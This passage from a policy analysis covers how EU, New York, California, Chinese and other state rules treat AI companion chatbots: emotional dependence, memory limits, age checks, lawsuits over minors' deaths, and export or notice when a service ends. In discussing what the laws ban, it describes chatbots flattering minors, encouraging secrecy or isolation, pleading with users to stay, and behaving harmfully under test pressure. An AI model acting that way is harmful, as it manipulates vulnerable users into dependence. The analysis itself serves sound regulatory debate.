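Companies can let users export a readable record of the relationship or a working copy of the companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend offering a record because it may help people make sense of the relationship. A working copy needs the character's instructions, its memories and a suitable model to run them. It gives users some independence from the company, and some of the users Eom and colleagues interviewed said they would move elsewhere if they lost access. It also gives users what they need for the repeated attempts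 at repair that Poonsiriwong and colleagues described. Adults should be able to have both, with a warning that the copy may not behave like the original. For someone who is trying to stop using the companion, the record alone is the better default.

A final ending works only if the company intends it to be final. The company should give users a date, say plainly whether the companion could ever return, and keep to what it said. If it might restore the model under pressure, it should say so, even though uncertainty makes the loss harder to accept.

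The right combination of measures depends on the person. If the company has to withdraw the model that the contented 78-year-old widower talks to, he needs long notice, a period when he can use both the old and new models, and a record he can keep. The blind man who finds his way around the city with an assistant doesn't need a farewell, but he does need a replacement that he has already tried on his usual routes before the old service stops.

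The 24-year-old who keeps deleting and reinstalling her companion app has the most to gain from a clear ending. Deleting the app hasn't worked because the character is still there when she reinstalls it. One of the Reddit users in the study left a companion by agreeing on rules with a separate, non-romantic assistant: no going back to the chat, no last message and no replacement character. The user thought support from others mattered most, and wrote, "I did not stay alone in my own head with it." The app could help her do something similar by letting her choose a date to permanently delete the character, offering her a record of the conversations beforehand, and not messaging her to win her back.

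## How laws combine the two approaches

Lawmakers have begun to require both approaches, but for different people. Most of the new rules restrict how an AI may behave with children (prevention by design) and require companies to respond when any user mentions suicide (mitigation after a relationship has formed). The man with the heating bill is an adult and isn't in crisis, so in most places these rules entitle him to little more than a notice that he is talking to an AI.

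### Four sets of rules

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | Before a bond forms | Once a bond exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed 17 September 2026 | Minors | No simulated relationships likely to create dependence; risk assessment; limits on memory | Continued monitoring of risks, except by small firms |
| New York, S9051B | Signed 28 October 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Under-18s, and adults who have not passed an age check | Twelve forbidden features | Nothing new; a 2025 law already requires referral to crisis services |
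| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | All users, with more protection for minors | Notice that the chatbot is an AI; no sexually explicit material for minors | Crisis protocol; break reminders for minors |
| China's measures on anthropomorphic AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | Adults and minors | Ban on services that induce emotional dependence | In the draft, a duty to watch for harmful use and step in |

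Before the proposal, the EU had no specific rules for AI companions, although Negreiro and Anaç (2026) point out that its AI Act and its laws on data protection and online services might apply to them. Article 14 of the proposal would cover both AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. According to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026), providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the aim more broadly, saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Article 14 would still let a chatbot comfort a child if this was unlikely to create dependence.

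New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s, without anyone having to predict dependence. A chatbot may not suggest to them that it is human, alive or feels emotions, imply a personal relationship with them, flatter them, ask unprompted questions about their feelings, or encourage secrecy or isolation. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship. A company can therefore break the law even if no child becomes attached, though children can still become dependent on chatbots with none of the twelve features.

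Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* explains that the state's 2025 law defines an AI companion partly by its memory of earlier conversations and its unprompted emotional questions. For users under 18, the new law forbids those questions and severely limits that memory, so it comes close to banning companions for them.

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, relies more on mitigation. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) summarises the law's main duties: a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, for minors, notices that the chatbot is an AI, reminders to take a break and a ban on sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they used the protocol, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Because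 these reports will count crises, they will not show how many users are dependent on chatbots.

In September 2026, California added more preventive requirements with a second law, SB 1119. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must submit to independent audits, according to a summary published by CalMatters.

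China's rules go furthest in protecting adults. Adults using Doubao lost their characters because the rules ban services that induce emotional dependence. A draft published in December 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would also have made providers monitor users for signs of harmful use, step in when they found any, and hand some conversations to a human operator when the user was at risk of self-harm. The American laws mostly lack this kind of secondary prevention. But the draft also prohibited content harmful to national interests or the social order, and companies could use the same monitoring of intimate conversations to detect dissent.

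### The pattern in twelve American states

Many states besides New York and California are legislating on chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by September, before New York signed S9051B.

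All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Ten add protections for minors, generally by requiring "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit content, rewards for continued use, and emotional manipulation and dependency. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require companies to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon's law calls for clinical expertise to guide that response.

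Some states extend the crisis protocols to eating disorders, violence or severe emotional crises, but Tobey and colleagues do not list gradual dependence among them. The preventive rules don't cover the 24-year-old who keeps deleting and reinstalling her companion app because she is too old, and she is not in enough danger to trigger the crisis protocols.

Connecticut has a stricter rule for minors, which forbids offering them a companion if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. California's governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2025. California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept from children any companion "foreseeably capable" of, for example, encouraging self-harm. Language models would struggle to meet this standard. Even the safest model in the CompanionSafe tests sometimes behaved harmfully under pressure, so a court that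 read "capable" literally might find that no current model could lawfully be a child's companion.

### What "likely to create emotional dependencies" means

The EU's phrase looks more moderate, but a provider would have to settle several questions before it could comply.

It would first have to decide what counts as emotional dependence. A child who confides in the same chatbot every day may be attached to it without being dependent. Roeingh suggests some signs that a chatbot has gone further, such as acting upset when the child leaves, presenting itself as irreplaceable or drawing the child away from other people. These signs are easy to check because they describe the chatbot's behavior, but dependence is a condition of the child, and its signs would include failed attempts to stop, or giving up friends and sleep to keep talking.

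Showing that a feature would "create" dependence requires comparing how many children become dependent with it and without it, because some lonely children would come to depend on any patient chatbot.

"Likely" is the hardest word to interpret. In the British trial, a possible early sign of dependence appeared slightly more often in adults with a warm version (about 25%) than in those with a cold one (21%). If "likely" means that a typical child would probably become dependent, almost any design would pass, including the warm version. The warm version would fail if "likely" means that the feature makes dependence more common.

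The second reading suits the law's purpose better, because companies release these products to a great many children. But regulators would then have to say how large an increase is too large, and for which children. As Roeingh notes, the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

### Testing before release

A provider could start by testing its chatbot with simulated children. One language model would play users of different ages over dozens of conversations, confiding in the chatbot, saying goodbye and mentioning friends. Another would check the replies for pleas to stay, jealousy and claims to be irreplaceable. This would take days and catch the worst designs, but it couldn't show whether real children would become dependent.

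The provider would need a large randomised trial lasting months to measure dependence. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 1,700 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 25%. Serious dependence is probably much rarer, and detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700 people per version.

It would also be hard to justify giving thousands of children a feature to find out whether it makes them dependent. A provider could test it first on adults, then on a smaller group of older teenagers whose parents had agreed, with rules for stopping early. It could then release the feature gradually and compare the children who had it with those still waiting. Monitoring after release would then be part of the test, so the EU's exemption for micro and small enterprises is a weakness. Dependence is most likely to show up after release, and a small companion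 app may pose more risk to each user than a large general-purpose assistant.

Many trials would be inconclusive, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. A July 2026 report for the European Commission recommended shifting it to providers, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). An unclear result keeps a feature off the market if providers have to show that it is safe, but lets it through if regulators have to show that it is harmful. For children, putting the burden on providers seems right for features that mainly make a chatbot seem to need them, since children would lose little without those features. It is harder to defend for a warm manner, which may comfort many children.

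Outsiders would still have to check the provider's work. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), published in December while the Act was still a proposal, supports Article 14 but recommends that its protections be clearly defined and independently verified. California's audits are a model for independent verification. However, SB 1119 calls for a summary of "any evaluation of each covered harm". If that covers only evaluations a company has already done, a company that never tested for a harm would have nothing to report.

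### The conflict over memory

The EU proposal and New York's law both limit what a chatbot may remember about a minor. Article 14 of the EU proposal would by default bar a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety. Roeingh explains that the Commission worries about systems gathering sensitive information and reinforcing harmful patterns over time. Memory can also make a chatbot seem like someone who knows the child, although memory had little effect on attachment in the British trial.

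New York's rule covers only information about a user's health, wellbeing and personal matters. A chatbot may not use such information if the user gave it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. It may remember where a girl got stuck in algebra, which Article 14 would bar by default, but not that she has been skipping meals. Unlike the EU proposal, New York's rule has no exception for safety.

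Memory helps a system notice danger. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot in the evening that he has been thinking about suicide, and the next morning writes only that he can't face school. By itself, the second message looks like an ordinary complaint. New York's 2025 law still requires a referral to crisis services when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, but the new law may stop the chatbot from using the first message to understand the second. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats a simpler example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The new law may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child.

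The EU's exception would allow both warnings, but a provider can't know which old conversations matter for safety unless some system reads them all. A separate safety system could do this and pass on only a short note, similar to OpenAI's safety summaries. The chatbot would then receive a warning that the boy might be in danger, but not what he had said about his favourite band.

It is less clear whether dependence itself counts as a safety matter. If it does, a provider could analyse months of a child's conversations for signs of it, but would have to keep the kind of intimate record the rule is meant to prevent. Otherwise, the provider couldn't use some of the best evidence of the dependence that Article 14 is supposed to prevent. A reasonable compromise would be to let the safety system keep only simple counts, such as how often a child talks past midnight or returns after saying they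 want to stop.

New York's restrictions would also apply to some careful designs. Suppose the man who came back from visiting his brother were 15. The rewritten greeting, which recalled that he had been nervous about the visit and asked how it went, uses a personal matter from an earlier session and may count as unsolicited talk about his emotions. If the assistant noticed that he kept mentioning his brother and suggested calling him, it could break the same rule. Even the rehearsal that Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose, in which the AI plays a possible new friend, might count as suggesting that the AI is a fictional human character. Strict prevention can therefore rule out measures that would help a teenager who is already attached.

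### Lawsuits over minors' deaths

Lawsuits come after the harm, but the prospect of paying damages can change what companies build. Character.AI and Google settled several suits involving minors in January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech. One concerned a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after forming an emotional relationship with a chatbot. A settlement compensates a family but produces no court ruling on whether the product's design was at fault, so other companies do not learn what the law requires of them.

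Matthew and Maria Raine have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicide in 2025. In October 2026 eight states also sued the company under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, as Levy reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Both cases concern ChatGPT, so developers can't assume that only companion apps will face such claims.

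The suits have already had effects outside the courts, including Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. Adam Raine's death also influenced legislation. California lawmakers called SB 1119 "Adam's Law" in the state Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that a sponsor of New York's bill cited his death when the Assembly passed it.

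But liability mainly pushes companies to prevent harms that people can sue over. A death can lead to a lawsuit, but a teenager who slowly loses his friends probably won't find a lawyer and would struggle to prove that the chatbot was the cause. Companies therefore have more reason to improve their response to suicidal users than to make their products less likely to cause dependence. Damages also deter only companies that can pay them, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nine months after the settlements.

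SB 243 makes smaller claims possible by letting an injured person recover at least $1,000 per violation. But these claims must rest on the duties in that law, which don't include a general duty to avoid creating dependence. New York's attorney general can bring a case even if no child has been injured. The office can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

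### Vague standards and strict penalties

New York's broad wording makes those penalties hard to predict. Brinsa cites another Future of Privacy Forum example, in which a child confides in a chatbot and it replies that it is proud of them. A court might see this as harmless support or as forbidden flattery. The law also applies to what a feature does "at any point" in an interaction, so a single bad reply might violate it.

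That is a problem with language models because their replies vary. If a model broke the rules in one reply out of 10,000, and New York's teenagers received a million replies a day, 100 of those replies would be forbidden. If each counted as a violation, which the law leaves unclear, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. A court could impose far less, but a cautious company might respond by making its assistant cold or by barring teenagers.

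Most other states require only reasonable measures, so a company that had trained and tested its model carefully would have a defence. But outsiders must then judge the company's procedures, whereas they can see a forbidden reply in a transcript. Lawmakers could strictly ban behaviour that is easy to recognise and has little value, such as encouraging secrecy, and require reasonable measures for flattery and talk about feelings, where good and bad replies can look similar.

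### Rules that reach ordinary assistants

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says that New York's law could force companies to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding tools, and that its vague language raises free speech concerns. Brinsa thinks some of the industry's objections are fair. The law covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. It exempts tools for research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so ChatGPT would not be exempt.

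California's definition is narrower but still uncertain. According to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025), SB 243 applies to a system that can sustain a relationship over many interactions and meet a user's social or emotional needs. Morrison Foerster reads it as aimed at companionship, not ordinary task-based chatbots. But a general-purpose assistant with memory can also sustain a relationship and meet those needs. The Legislature excluded bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but that exclusion doesn't cover an assistant people use for everything.

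A law limited to companion apps would be clearer, but it would miss most of the relationships it was meant to address. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of French children in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI at least weekly, and 14% of generative AI users in that age group said they confided in it. Covering general-purpose assistants is therefore justified, but the rules should leave useful functions alone. Some of New York's rules do this in practice. For example, an assistant comparing two opening paragraphs can explain why the second is clearer without presenting this as its personal opinion. It would be harder to preserve a tutor's ability to remember a pupil's exam nerves.

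### Age checks and other ways to protect children

In New York, operators may give a user the restricted features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. If the contented 78-year-old widower lived there, he would have to pass an age check to keep a companion that remembered his late wife. He couldn't just state his age, because the law accepts a user's word only when the user claims to be a minor. Operators must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't use government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must normally delete the information afterwards. These protections make the check less intrusive, but some adults will still refuse it.

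Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes checking everyone's age. The paper, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, proposes that parents mark a child's device once so that apps and websites can recognise an underage user. This would spare the widower an age check. However, it would protect only children whose parents set the mark, and parents may not see the need. In the French survey, 26% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI weekly according to parents' answers, compared with 40% according to the children's own. The mark could reliably identify many minors, but apps and websites could not assume that everyone without it was an adult.

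Ambrose also warns lawmakers against an "addiction" narrative and against scapegoating sycophancy. The first warning is reasonable, since researchers have not established attachment to chatbots as a distinct addiction. The second is less convincing because, in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy drew people towards the AI for advice.

Members of the European Parliament instead proposed restricting access by setting a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agree, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. This rule would be easier to understand than Article 14 and would not require predicting dependence. But it would not improve the design for those whose parents agreed, and it would exclude younger teenagers who benefit from AI companions.

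### What the law requires when a service ends

S9051B contains no duty to warn users or help them when a service ends, and Tobey and colleagues identify no such duty among the common requirements of the twelve state laws. Under China's draft, however, providers were to take steps such as giving advance notice before they withdrew a companionship feature.

The omission matters because preventive laws themselves end relationships. On 1 January 2027, a 16-year-old in New York may find that a character that has called itself her friend since the summer now denies any relationship and can't use what she told it the day before. Companies had about nine weeks between the signing and that date, and S9051B does not require them to tell her about the change. Enforcement could end relationships more abruptly, since Levy reports that penalties could include shutting down a chatbot.

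Lawmakers could require companies to notify existing users before a preventive rule changes their companion, and to offer minors a human contact during the transition. In California, the assessment required before an operator substantially modifies a chatbot could also cover how the change will affect children who are attached to the current version.
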